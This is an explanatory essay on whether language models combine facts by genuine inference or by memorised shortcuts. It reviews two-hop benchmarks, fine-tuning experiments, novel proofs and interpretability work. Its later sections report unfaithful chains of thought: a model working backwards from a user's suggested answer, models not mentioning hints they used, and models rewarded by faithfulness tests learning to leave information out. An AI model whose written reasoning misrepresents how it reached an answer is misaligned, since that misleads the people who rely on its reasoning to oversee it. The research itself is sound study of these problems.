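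Frank and colleagues explain this as competition between two brain systems. They propose that disrupting the hippocampus gives more influence to the striatum, a deeper region that learns from reward. People on the drug initially had more trouble than the others with the middle premise pairs, which can't be solved from reward history alone.

*Implicit transitive inference and the human hippocampus* (Greene, 2007) objected that the drug may act on other parts of the brain, may not shut down the hippocampus, and may affect implicit memory too. Frank and colleagues replied that they needed only partial disruption of the hippocampus, and that switching off other regions people use for the task should have made performance worse. A review, *The Neuropharmacology of Implicit Learning*, found their explanation consistent with other evidence but agreed with Greene that other causes remain possible.

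To imitate the drug, Russin and colleagues disabled two premise-reading heads in each small transformer while it learned a fixed list and wrote out its reasoning. Afterwards, these networks were better than intact ones at answering questions about new pairs from the learned list, but worse at deriving answers from new premises. This fits the idea that networks have less need to learn the order when they can derive the answers.

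But disabling two random heads harmed derivation about as much, and also improved performance on interior pairs, though by less. Disabling the premise-reading heads gave a higher score on interior pairs than disabling random heads in only seven of the ten networks. The researchers had also chosen the training settings after looking at three of the networks. Disabling the premise-reading heads improved performance on interior pairs in six of the other seven. Across a wider range of settings, reasoning during training didn't consistently reduce what intact networks learned about the list.

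The comparison with the brain also matches the hippocampus to two different processes. Russin and colleagues compare erasing the rank direction with damage to the hippocampus in rats, which implies that the hippocampus stores learned orders. But they compare disabling the premise-reading heads with midazolam, which Frank and colleagues think also works by disrupting the hippocampus. Frank and colleagues attribute the improvement on midazolam to learned reward values, so it isn't evidence that people were comparing positions in an ordered representation.

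### How training favours one process

Whether a network learns to read answers from memory or derive them step by step seems to depend on how varied its training is. Storing a list's order takes effort once, and each answer then takes a single comparison. Deriving answers needs no preparation but takes several steps per question. For example, if learning a list takes 160 steps and a learner faces 500 questions about items three places apart on average, deriving every answer takes 1,500 steps. Storing the order takes 160 + 500 = 660 steps if all the questions concern one list, but 100 × 160 + 500 = 16,500 if they are spread over 100 lists.

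Russin and colleagues tested this by training networks on 100 different orders of the same items, with a cue indicating which order applied. The *m*th most common order appeared with a frequency proportional to 1/*m*^*α*. When *α* was 0, all the orders were equally common, and the networks became good at deriving answers from new premises but poor at answering from memory. When *α* was high, one order dominated, and the networks became good at answering from memory but poor at deriving answers. They did well at both when *α* was between 2 and 4, where the most common order made up about 61% to 92% of the training. In a separate experiment, networks forgot a list faster when they also learned conflicting orders of the same items than when they learned the same number of lists with different items.

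This may help explain why, as far as Russin and colleagues know, no animal has shown a reversed distance effect. A pigeon that practises one list for thousands of trials can memorise it, so it gains little from learning to derive the order step by step. Most animal experiments also test the list that the animal has practised, and people don't show the reversed effect under those conditions either. A fairer test might teach monkeys many conflicting orders of the same pictures, with the premises for each new order visible on the screen, and measure whether they take longer to choose between pictures that are further apart in the order.

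## Ruling out answers learned during training

An experimenter who taught monkeys many conflicting orders could still count how often each monkey had seen each pair. Experimenters have no such count for commercial language models. This is probably the biggest obstacle to testing them for inference, because a model trained on the answer can pass however carefully the experimenter balances the premises. For example, leaving out the end items does not help if the training data included the fact that B beats D.

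Invented names largely rule out learned answers when the premises are in the prompt, and premises that contradict real-world knowledge show how much that knowledge interferes with reasoning. But neither method can show whether a model combines facts it learned in training. If a model knows both premises, it has probably read a lot about the items in them, and some of that text may have stated the conclusion.

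### Questions that no ranking can answer

Much of the research on this problem uses two-hop questions, which join two facts through something they share. One example is "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" John Lennon performed *Imagine*, and his spouse was Yoko Ono, so Lennon is the intermediate answer that links the song to Ono.

Two-hop questions combine two different relations, so they aren't transitive inference in the strict sense, but this makes them useful as a control. A model can answer every question about an ordered list by comparing one score per item, wherever the scores came from. It can't work out whom the performer of *Imagine* married by ranking songs, singers and spouses, so a correct answer can't come from comparing item values. The model could still have learned a direct link between the song and Yoko Ono, since many articles mention both.

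Models often know both facts needed to answer a question but still get it wrong when they have to answer immediately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) credits Press and colleagues with naming this the compositionality gap, and notes that the failures vary between subject areas and settings. This variation could arise because some subjects offer more direct links than others, or because models combine familiar facts more easily than obscure ones.

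### Removing questions with a possible shortcut

One solution is to discard any question whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues used this method to build a dataset called SOCRATES. They illustrate the problem by asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could correctly answer "the United States" without using her birth year, 1984, either because Johansson and the United States often appeared together in its training data or because the United States is a common answer to questions about countries.

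The researchers searched 4.8 billion documents and removed questions whose subject and answer appeared in the same document. They also chose the relations carefully and removed questions that a model might guess or answer from a partial match. By these standards, about 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to shortcuts. Models may not have used a shortcut on all of those questions, but a correct answer to any of them is poor evidence that a model combined two facts.

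On SOCRATES, the best models succeeded about 80% of the time without written reasoning when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 6% of the time when it was a year. Later models do much better on questions of this kind, but the gap is still informative. The high score suggests that models could combine some facts without a direct link, while the low score suggests they had no general procedure that worked for every pair of facts they knew. One possible reason for the gap is that text about a person often mentions their country but may give their year of birth only once, so the model recalls the country more readily when it processes the name.

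The filter can err in both directions. The 4.8 billion documents only approximate a commercial model's actual training text, and a search for two names will miss a page that uses a nickname or another language. The filter will also have removed some good questions, because two names can appear far apart in a long document without the model learning any link between them. The remaining questions tend to be about less famous subjects, so a failure may only mean that the model didn't know one of the two facts.

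### Teaching invented facts

Researchers don't have to search the training text if they make up the facts themselves. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 sets of facts about fictional characters. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on these facts, meaning that they trained the finished models further.

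For 450 of the sets, the training also included the two-hop question (in which city was Russ's spouse born?), answered both with and without written steps, so the models saw many examples of how to answer such questions. For the other 243, the models learned only the single facts, each worded in 30 ways. The experiment tested whether they could answer the two-hop questions about these 243 sets.

All four models recalled the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but they performed at chance when they had to answer immediately. Balesni and colleagues also measured how much probability Llama and Qwen assigned to the correct city, which can reveal partial knowledge even when the answer is wrong. The correct city received about as much probability as a city picked at random from the other answers.

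The researchers tried two remedies on Llama. A network processes its input one layer after another, so it has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than the spouse's birthplace. If training stored facts in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy should be near 50%. It wasn't, but the researchers still forced the first facts into earlier layers and the second facts into later ones. Separately, they trained the model to represent the intermediate answer partway through processing. Neither remedy produced correct answers.

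It would be easy to conclude that language models can't combine facts without writing. But the result changed when the researchers changed how the models acquired the facts:

| Source of the two facts | Immediate answers to two-hop questions |
|---|---|
| Both invented, learned from separate documents | At chance |
| Both invented, learned from the same document | Above chance |
| Both invented, stated in the prompt | Above chance |
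| One invented, one known from original training | About 20% correct |

A correct answer is weak evidence of inference if the facts it depends on appeared in the same training document. A model trained on a document that mentions Russ, Hay and Showing together can learn a direct link from Russ to Showing, much as B can gain value from appearing beside A. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation.

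The prompt result is stronger. Each prompt mixed the facts about Russ with facts about ten other couples in random order, so the model couldn't succeed reliably by naming the only city in the prompt. The characters also had not appeared in its training data. However, this result shows only that the model could combine facts given in the prompt.

The last row is the most important for in-weights knowledge. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts linking fictional people to real things, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala. They then asked two-hop questions about the real things without naming them, such as when Nadia's favourite language was released. They used 17 sets of invented facts and 63 kinds of question. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop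 questions correctly without writing anything first. It would know both facts about 64% of the time, so if it could succeed only in those cases, it combined the facts in roughly three out of ten of them.

Balesni and colleagues call this definitive evidence of latent reasoning, because no text could have linked Nadia to Scala's release year. This seems right in general, although experimenters need to choose names carefully. Another invented fact was that Nadia was born in Finland, and her surname, Virtanen, is common there. A model could therefore answer some questions about Nadia's country from her surname alone, although the surname wouldn't lead it to Scala.

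A critic could also say, perhaps fairly, that training attached Nadia's name to everything the model associates with Scala. But an undirected association would not be enough for the model to give the release year when asked for the year and the creator when asked for the creator. A process that selects the right fact about the right intermediate item does what two-hop inference requires, even if it is built from associations.

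The failure with two invented facts is much weaker evidence than the success with one, because it shows only that these four models, after this kind of fine-tuning, didn't combine facts from separate documents. Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model that learns "Russ's spouse is Hay" learns to produce Hay as an answer, but in a form it can't use to look up Hay's birthplace. Writing the name down solves this because the name becomes part of the input. Scala may have been easier to use because the model had already seen it in many sentences, both as the answer and as the subject. But the researchers found the difference surprising and left it unexplained.

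Training a model from scratch gives even more control than fine-tuning. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), each test question followed six statements, three giving people's birth years and three saying that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, didn't reliably beat 33.3%, the score expected from guessing among the three years. Only the standard transformers of that size reached about 50%, and only when the prompt contained no background text. A model that could rule out one year and guessed between the other two would also score 50%.

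Llama 3 8B has about as many parameters but was trained on far more text, and it did combine facts in its prompt. The two tasks differ too much to compare directly. Still, *Physics of Language Models* describes latent two-hop reasoning as emerging late in training, so a failure in a small or briefly trained model is weak evidence about larger ones.

### Combining facts that nobody would combine

Invented facts give a clean test, but models seem to handle them differently from facts they learned in their original training. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt tested models on real facts that people have almost no reason to combine. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Plenty of text gives his age at death or the atomic numbers of the elements, but hardly any would mention Tesla and the right element together for this reason.

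Greenblatt added several other controls:

- Each type of question had many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. The same was true of the intermediate answers.
- Each step required a real lookup. Greenblatt avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", because they so often accompany the president's name that a model can treat them as another name for the same person.
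- Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models in the test, got 99.7% of the single facts right, and 96.8% of the combined questions when it could reason in writing. Its failures without writing were therefore seldom due to missing facts or confusing questions.

Without written reasoning, the models got these scores:

| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
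| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The Claude and Gemini scores come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. These numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the network more positions at which to compute before it responds. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored lower, at 46% and 18%. This gap is some further evidence against memorised answers, since a model that had stored an answer would probably gain less from extra computation.

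If Gemini 3 Pro joined two facts successfully 60% of the time, and each extra link were equally reliable, it should get 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of three-hop questions right. It got 34%. The same reasoning predicts about 22% on four-hop questions, but every model scored at or near chance on those. The comparison is rough because the questions differed in more than their length. Still, it suggests that the models reached a limit on how many steps they could carry out, which is hard to explain if they were recalling whole answers.

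The main doubt about the Gemini figures is whether the model answered without reasoning. Google doesn't let users turn the model's reasoning off, so Greenblatt started the model's answer for it and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt put the chance that undisclosed reasoning had greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%. Even if it had, the model would have derived the answers in hidden written reasoning rather than recalled them from training.

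In 2023, the researcher Leo Gao publicly asked whether models would be able, by 2026, to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got this right in all 128 attempts, but people had been discussing that exact sum online for three years, so the models may have learned the answer during training. The two models also got over 85% of a new set of similar sums right, which is more convincing because Greenblatt had kept that set off the public internet.

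OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, can follow longer chains. One test used questions newly made up for it, including four versions of the same puzzle. The model had to name the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor gave his name to a city's airport. Only the description of the city changed:

| Description of the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
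|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The national capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Each version has the same answer, so a general preference for that element can't explain why Astra's accuracy fell as the description got longer. The extra steps evidently affected its accuracy. But the 20 or 50 attempts were all at versions of one puzzle, so they are much less informative than attempts at the same number of different puzzles would be.

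Astra also did well when the facts were in the prompt. Given lookup tables and a chain of up to ten lookups, it was always right without writing any steps, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%. The improvement may come from Astra's architecture. Sebastian Raschka discusses rumours that it is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers more than once and so allows more steps before each word. Raschka also mentions rumours that Astra hides its chain of thought, though OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning on the puzzles above. As with Gemini, hidden reasoning would change how we describe the process, but the answers would still be derived rather than remembered.

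Broader tests of immediate answers mix recall with reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff extended Greenblatt's research to 43 benchmarks and 14 models. They estimated that, without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 could correctly answer, half the time, questions that take people about three minutes, and that the length of question models could answer at this rate had doubled roughly every year since 2019. They acknowledge that some questions test factual recall, so the trend is an imperfect measure of reasoning. A person might need three minutes to work out something that a model has memorised. The researchers keep their datasets private to stop future models from training on them.

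### Removing cues from the facts

The prompt may give away the answer even when a model has never seen the question before. In *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024) tested this by giving models two facts and damaging the facts in various ways. If a model is combining the facts, damage that destroys the link between them should make its answers less accurate.

The experiments used two versions of Llama 2 and Flan-T5, all old and small by current standards. The first dataset, QASC, consists of multiple-choice science questions. Given no facts, Llama 2 13B got 55% right and Flan-T5 got 79%, so many of the answers came from knowledge the models already had or from clues in the options. Flan-T5 had been trained on QASC. Given both facts and worked examples, the models scored 90% and 97%.

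The researchers then removed the words the two facts shared, which is like deleting B from "A beats B" and "B beats C". Llama's accuracy fell only from 90% to 88%, and Flan-T5's from 97% to 90%. Deleting the answer words from the facts lowered accuracy more, by 15 and 14 percentage points. Shuffling the words within each fact made little difference. The models weren't putting the words back in order first, because when asked to do so, Llama succeeded 10% of the time and Flan-T5 21%.

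The second dataset, Bamboogle, was a better test because the models knew few of the answers. It has no answer options, and the researchers scored responses by how many words they shared with the correct answer:

| Information in the prompt | Llama 2 13B | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 6 | 22 |
| First fact only | 28 | 37 |
| Second fact only | 10 | 95 |
| Both facts, with worked examples | 74 | 96 |
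| Both facts, with the words shuffled | 63 | 77 |
| Both facts, with gibberish answers | 49 | 97 |
| Both facts, shuffled and with gibberish answers | 10 | 59 |

A model that sees a question starting with "when" can look for a date in the facts and copy it. To block this shortcut, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the dates, numbers and names in the answers with gibberish. Llama's score fell by 25 points, but Flan-T5's didn't fall. The researchers took this as a sign that Flan-T5 might be capable of transitive reasoning.

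The third row of the table undermines this claim. Flan-T5 scored 95 with only the second fact, so it hardly needed the first one. The second fact always contained the answer, and a model can copy the part that fits the question even if it can't work out how the two are related. Flan-T5 could have copied a gibberish string in the same way. The claim needs evidence that Flan-T5 did worse on the gibberish version without the first fact, but the researchers didn't report that test.

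Adding extra facts to the prompt would also have helped, because when a prompt contains only one plausible answer, any method of finding it looks like reasoning. Balesni and colleagues avoided this problem by including eleven couples in each prompt, so the model needs the first fact to know which of the eleven cities is relevant.

Researchers could delete a premise as a simple control in almost any test of in-context information. If the model's accuracy stays the same without a premise that the inference requires, most of its correct answers weren't inferences from that premise. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, since an incomplete prompt may also confuse a model that was relying on a shortcut.

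### Solving problems that nobody had solved

A model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist when it was trained. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 mathematical problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the approximations standard methods give is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. The proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). About 45% of the papers in the release had computer-checkable code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, six weeks later, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove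 the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean.

The proofs are much better evidence than the verdicts would have been. Mathematicians had long expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, so a model that answered "true" might only have been repeating them. The verdict on the unit distance problem, however, was surprising. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture, so it couldn't have reached its answer by agreeing with the conjecture.

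Novelty still depends on what other people knew at the time. Three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the Unique Games proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026). When people and a model work on a problem at the same time, part of the solution may already exist in a talk or a draft. However, the training text is very unlikely to have contained a complete proof of a famous conjecture that nobody had noticed.

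These results rule out recall of the whole answer, and so refute the simplest form of the claim that language models only repeat what they have read. The models could still have recalled parts of the answer. Quanta Magazine describes the unit distance result as innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field, so those ideas already existed. Most human proofs also build on existing ideas, and transitive inference draws a new conclusion from premises that are already known.

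The Unique Games proof seems to contain new parts as well. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and uses a strange recursive construction. But in messages that Aaronson quotes in *Shtetl-Optimized*, Moshkovitz complained that the paper mentions earlier results without explaining why they apply, and that its citations are often irrelevant. The paper therefore doesn't reliably show where its ideas came from, even though its argument is correct.

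A correct proof also doesn't show how the model found each step. Suppose a model proposes steps by loose association and each is valid 99% of the time. It would write a thousand valid steps in a row only about once in 23,000 attempts, so a long correct proof written in one go would be strong evidence of a more reliable method. But if a program checked each step and let the model retry the invalid ones, the same model would need only about 1,010 proposals on average to finish a thousand-step proof. Even if only one proposal in a hundred were valid, it would need about 100,000.

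This doesn't make association a good explanation of the proofs. Lean can reject an invalid step, but it can't identify which of the countless valid steps will lead to the Unique Games Conjecture. The model has to choose useful steps, and random choices would almost never complete a proof. It's unclear how much of that choice resembles deduction and how much resembles a trained hunch, and the same is true for mathematicians.

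A model's best work also doesn't show how it handles an easy question. A model that can prove a famous conjecture can surely work out from four premises that B ranks above D, but it may well answer from memory, as a mathematician would, when asked whether Everest is higher than Mont Blanc.

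## Evidence from inside the model and from its written reasoning

If a model is open, researchers can examine its activations, the numbers it computes between reading a question and answering it. With most models, they can also read at least some written reasoning. Both kinds of evidence are easy to over-interpret.

### Three grades of internal evidence

Suppose a model has learned the five-item list and correctly picks B over D. A researcher suspects that it compared positions in an ordered representation. Evidence from the activations could support this to three different degrees:

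| Grade | What the researcher shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A formula recovers each item's rank from the activations | The model may not use this information |
| Varies with the answer | The ranks are clearer when the model is right or confident | Something else may cause both |
| Changes the answer | Moving B below D on the scale makes the model choose D | The scale may hold learned values, not positions |

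The usual decoding formula is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that predicts some quantity. A language model has thousands of activations for each word, so a probe can usually fit any ordering of five items perfectly, including a wrong one. A good fit is stronger evidence that the model encodes the order if the probe also predicts the ranks of items that the researcher left out of the fit. Even then, the model may not use those ranks. For example, it might carry information about the populations of five cities while answering a question about their climates.

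Changing the activations is a better test, but the answer has to change in the right way, because damaging a network almost anywhere can cause mistakes. If the model compares positions, moving B to just below D should make it choose C and D over B, without changing its choice between C and E. Russin and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-32B only partly meet this standard. Erasing the rank direction made the model less accurate, but reversing it didn't reverse the answers.

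Even a perfect result wouldn't distinguish positions from learned values, because a system that compares item strengths would also switch to D if a researcher lowered B's strength. The intervention identifies the quantity the model uses, but researchers need to look at training to learn how it acquired that quantity.

### Ranks along a line

In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh trained one-layer transformers with about 50,000 parameters on neighbouring pairs from lists of 10, 15 or 20 items. These networks represent each item as a list of numbers called an embedding. Singh found the direction along which the embeddings varied most and compared each item's position along it with its rank. The two were essentially uncorrelated before training. With 15 items, the correlation reached 0.96 at the point in training when the network did best on the test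 pairs.

The network also chose more confidently between items that were further apart on the line. The embeddings became more line-like as accuracy on the test pairs rose, well after the network had learned the premise pairs, and later became less line-like as that accuracy fell. Such a small network probably uses an arrangement this neat, but Singh didn't move items along the line to see whether the answers changed, and describes the results as correlational.

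Singh then looked for similar lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model trained on ordinary text. The model processed digits, months and size words such as "tiny" and "gigantic" one at a time, with no question attached. The correlation with rank was about 0.81 for digits and 0.41 for months. Singh suggests the months fit a line poorly because they form a cycle, with December next to January.

The correlation for months may mean very little. Singh examined the three directions of greatest variation, and the correlation for digits came from the second. For 12 randomly placed items, the best correlation among three directions would average about 0.4. Ten randomly placed items would reach 0.81 only about 1% of the time, so the result for digits is more convincing. However, when a probe was tested on digits left out of the fit, it did worse than always guessing the average rank in some middle layers.

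The directions for the three lists were also nearly perpendicular to one another, so the model doesn't seem to put everything on one general scale. These results reach only the lowest grade because the model wasn't comparing anything, so it gave no answers that could vary with the ranks.

### Inferring that the rules have changed

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, studied a different kind of inference but did intervene. In their task, a model receives one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "zir", chooses left or right, and is told whether it was correct. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct side switches for all four words without warning.

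After the change, a model that learns each word separately will get each one wrong, but a model that infers the change from one mistake can get the other three right immediately. As with the monkeys' linked lists, the right choice for an item changes without any new experience of that item.

Zeng and Wang ran 30 sessions with each of 11 open models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They counted a session as showing inference if the model did reliably better than chance on the next new word after its first mistake. They then compared the models' activations in sessions with and without inference.

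A linear classifier could identify the current word more than 99% of the time in sessions both with and without inference, so its accuracy didn't distinguish the two. But a classifier trained to recognise the current set of rules from two of the words could recognise it from the other two 85% of the time in sessions with inference, compared with 75% in sessions without. The model's representation of the rules was therefore more general, and less tied to particular words, in sessions with inference.

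Part of this difference may come from which model was answering rather than how it answered. Larger models showed inference more often, and the rules were also easier to decode from their activations.

Zeng and Wang next trained the models to represent the difference between the two sets of rules as a consistent direction in their activations, without training them to predict any answers. The share of sessions showing inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%, and accuracy on the first new word after a mistake rose from 45% to 63%. Training only the early layers had little effect, while training only the later ones raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

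This is causal evidence about the training, but weaker evidence about the representation. The training used the true set of rules for each trial, which is what the model had to infer in the test. The models may therefore have improved because they learned to recognise the rules, whatever shape the representation took. Repeating the training with the rule labels shuffled would help check this. A more direct test would be to replace the representation of one set of rules with that of the other mid-session and see whether the model switched sides on all four words.

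### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made this kind of replacement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have inferred that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have used a direct link between Dallas and Austin, which presumably appear together in a lot of text.

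The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers built a more readable approximation of the model out of 30 million features, many of which are active for a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
2. They traced how the features influenced one another on this prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. Together, these promoted "Austin".
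3. They suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing Dallas weakened Texas but hardly affected the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made it complete the sentence with something other than a capital.
4. They identified features for California using the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed Texas and activated California. The model answered "Sacramento".

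The last step meets the standard for changing the answer, because Sacramento is the correct conclusion if the state is California. Random damage would be unlikely to produce that particular answer, and a direct link from Dallas to Austin alone would not explain it either. The features for "capital" explain why the model chose Sacramento rather than Los Angeles, which a simple association with California should also bring up.

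However, Lindsey and colleagues also found direct positive connections from the Dallas features to the Austin features. They describe the two-step reasoning as coexisting with this "shortcut" reasoning, and both contributed to the same answer.

A successful replacement doesn't show whether the route through Texas or the direct shortcut contributed more to the answer. Suppose the route through Texas adds 3 points to Austin's score, the shortcut adds 2, and the model picks the city with the highest score. Replacing Texas with California lowers Austin's score from 5 to 2 and gives Sacramento 3, so the answer changes even though the shortcut had supplied two fifths of Austin's original score. If the shortcut added 4 points, the model would still pick Austin unless the researchers activated California more strongly than the model normally does. This strength matters in practice, since Lindsey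 and colleagues sometimes needed a larger change to alter the answer when the replacement wasn't a US state.

The model seems to have both inferred Austin and used a shortcut, as Allen suspected rats do, so it may be better to ask whether it would still have answered correctly without the shortcut. Questions with no likely direct link to their answers, such as those in SOCRATES, test this without examining the model's internals.

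The Dallas experiment also can't show how often the model reasons in two steps, because Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published successful examples. Their approximation of the model is imperfect and doesn't explain why the model attends to some earlier words more than others.

### Valid steps and the steps that produced the answer

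A model can write a valid derivation, such as that Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas, without having used it to produce its answer. Written reasoning therefore doesn't remove the need to examine the model's internals. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found an unfaithful chain of thought in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model was asked for 5 times the cosine of 23,423, and the user claimed to have got 4. It couldn't calculate the cosine directly, and the researchers inferred from its features that it had divided 4 by 5 and written the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When they changed the user's answer, the written steps changed to reach the new one. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which the model could calculate, a suggested answer had no such effect.

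Conversely, a correct answer can follow an invalid derivation. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems with up to 15 operations, whose derivations a program can check step by step. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs in each manatee, then asks for the number of organs per marsh. The models had only 124 million parameters, so the results may not carry over to large models.

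Models trained only on valid derivations still wrote invalid ones when the problems got longer. At 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid derivation. More than half of these derivations had no errors in format or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. Using the wrong quantity isn't always a serious error, because the checker also rejects steps where the wrong quantity happens to have the same value as the right one.

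Puduppully and colleagues then trained other models on damaged derivations paired with the correct answers:

| Derivations used in training | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |

Models trained on either kind of damaged derivation never produced a valid one. Those trained on derivations from other problems still solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, so they must have found those answers without using what they wrote. On long problems they did little better than always answering zero, which scores about 15%. The models trained on lightly shuffled derivations did as well as those trained on valid ones. Their derivations may still have contained most of the useful intermediate results, in an order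 that the checker wouldn't accept.

In an experiment on harder problems, by contrast, *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) reports that models trained on derivations unrelated to their problems did about as well as models trained on correct ones, and generalised better to unfamiliar problems. So the content of the steps evidently matters more for some tasks than for others.

Even when a model uses what it wrote, the text may not show how the model produced it. *State over Tokens* (2025) gives the example of a program that writes 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 before 42. The program needs those numbers to continue, but they don't show how it computed each one. Similarly, a model might recall "B beats D" from memory rather than inferring it, write it down, and use it in the next step.

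### Altering the written steps

Changing a model's written steps can test whether it uses them. If the answer stays the same, the steps seem not to have mattered.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, removing a sentence changed the answer 0.1% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini. They conclude that o4-mini was reasoning genuinely and that GPT-5.4's steps were decorative.

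Neither conclusion follows. GPT-5.4 may have written several sentences that each supported the answer, so no single one was necessary. The 88% figure is suspiciously high for a question with two possible answers, since even random guessing would leave the answer unchanged about half the time. Given only one of its sentences, o4-mini reproduced its answer 1.6% of the time, also far below the rate expected from guessing. The model may often have failed to give a usable answer.

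Some tests corrupt steps instead of removing them. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that these tests can make copying look like reasoning. Many standard solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". For Qwen 2.5-3B, corrupting the last third of the solution lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed only the line that stated the answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points, so the model had mostly been reading the answer from that line.

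Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong final line. Models with about 7 billion parameters almost never answered correctly, while Qwen 2.5-32B followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time. The models were reading solutions they hadn't written, so the result doesn't show that they ignore their own steps while writing them. Garcia recommends also testing each model with the question alone, because corrupting the steps can't reveal much if the model didn't need them.

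Rewarding models for passing such tests reveals further problems. *CRoS* (2026) found that models rewarded for depending on steps that researchers cut off learned to leave out information. Under two such rewards, only 27% and 30% of their chains of thought explicitly derived the answer. Another reward, for changing the answer after researchers inserted a mistake, reduced exploration and self-correction. This makes sense because a model that notices and fixes the mistake will keep its answer and fail the test, so an unchanged answer can be a sign of careful reasoning.

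### Hints that the model doesn't mention

Another approach is to give the model a hint and check whether its written reasoning mentions using it. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answers into questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it only 25% of the time on average, and R1 only 39%.

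*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) uses this kind of evidence to argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that failing to mention a hint isn't the same as reasoning unfaithfully, because a model's internal computation may not translate neatly into a list of steps. This seems right, but if a model used a hint and wrote an argument that doesn't mention it, a reader who takes the argument as the source of the answer will be wrong.

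The hints were also simple, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is A. The model can use a hint like that without writing anything, and the Anthropic researchers limit their conclusion to settings where written reasoning isn't necessary.

### When the model needs the steps

The main reply to the hint experiments is METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B maths problems that they couldn't solve, along with hints that took more working out than those in the earlier experiments. One hint gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

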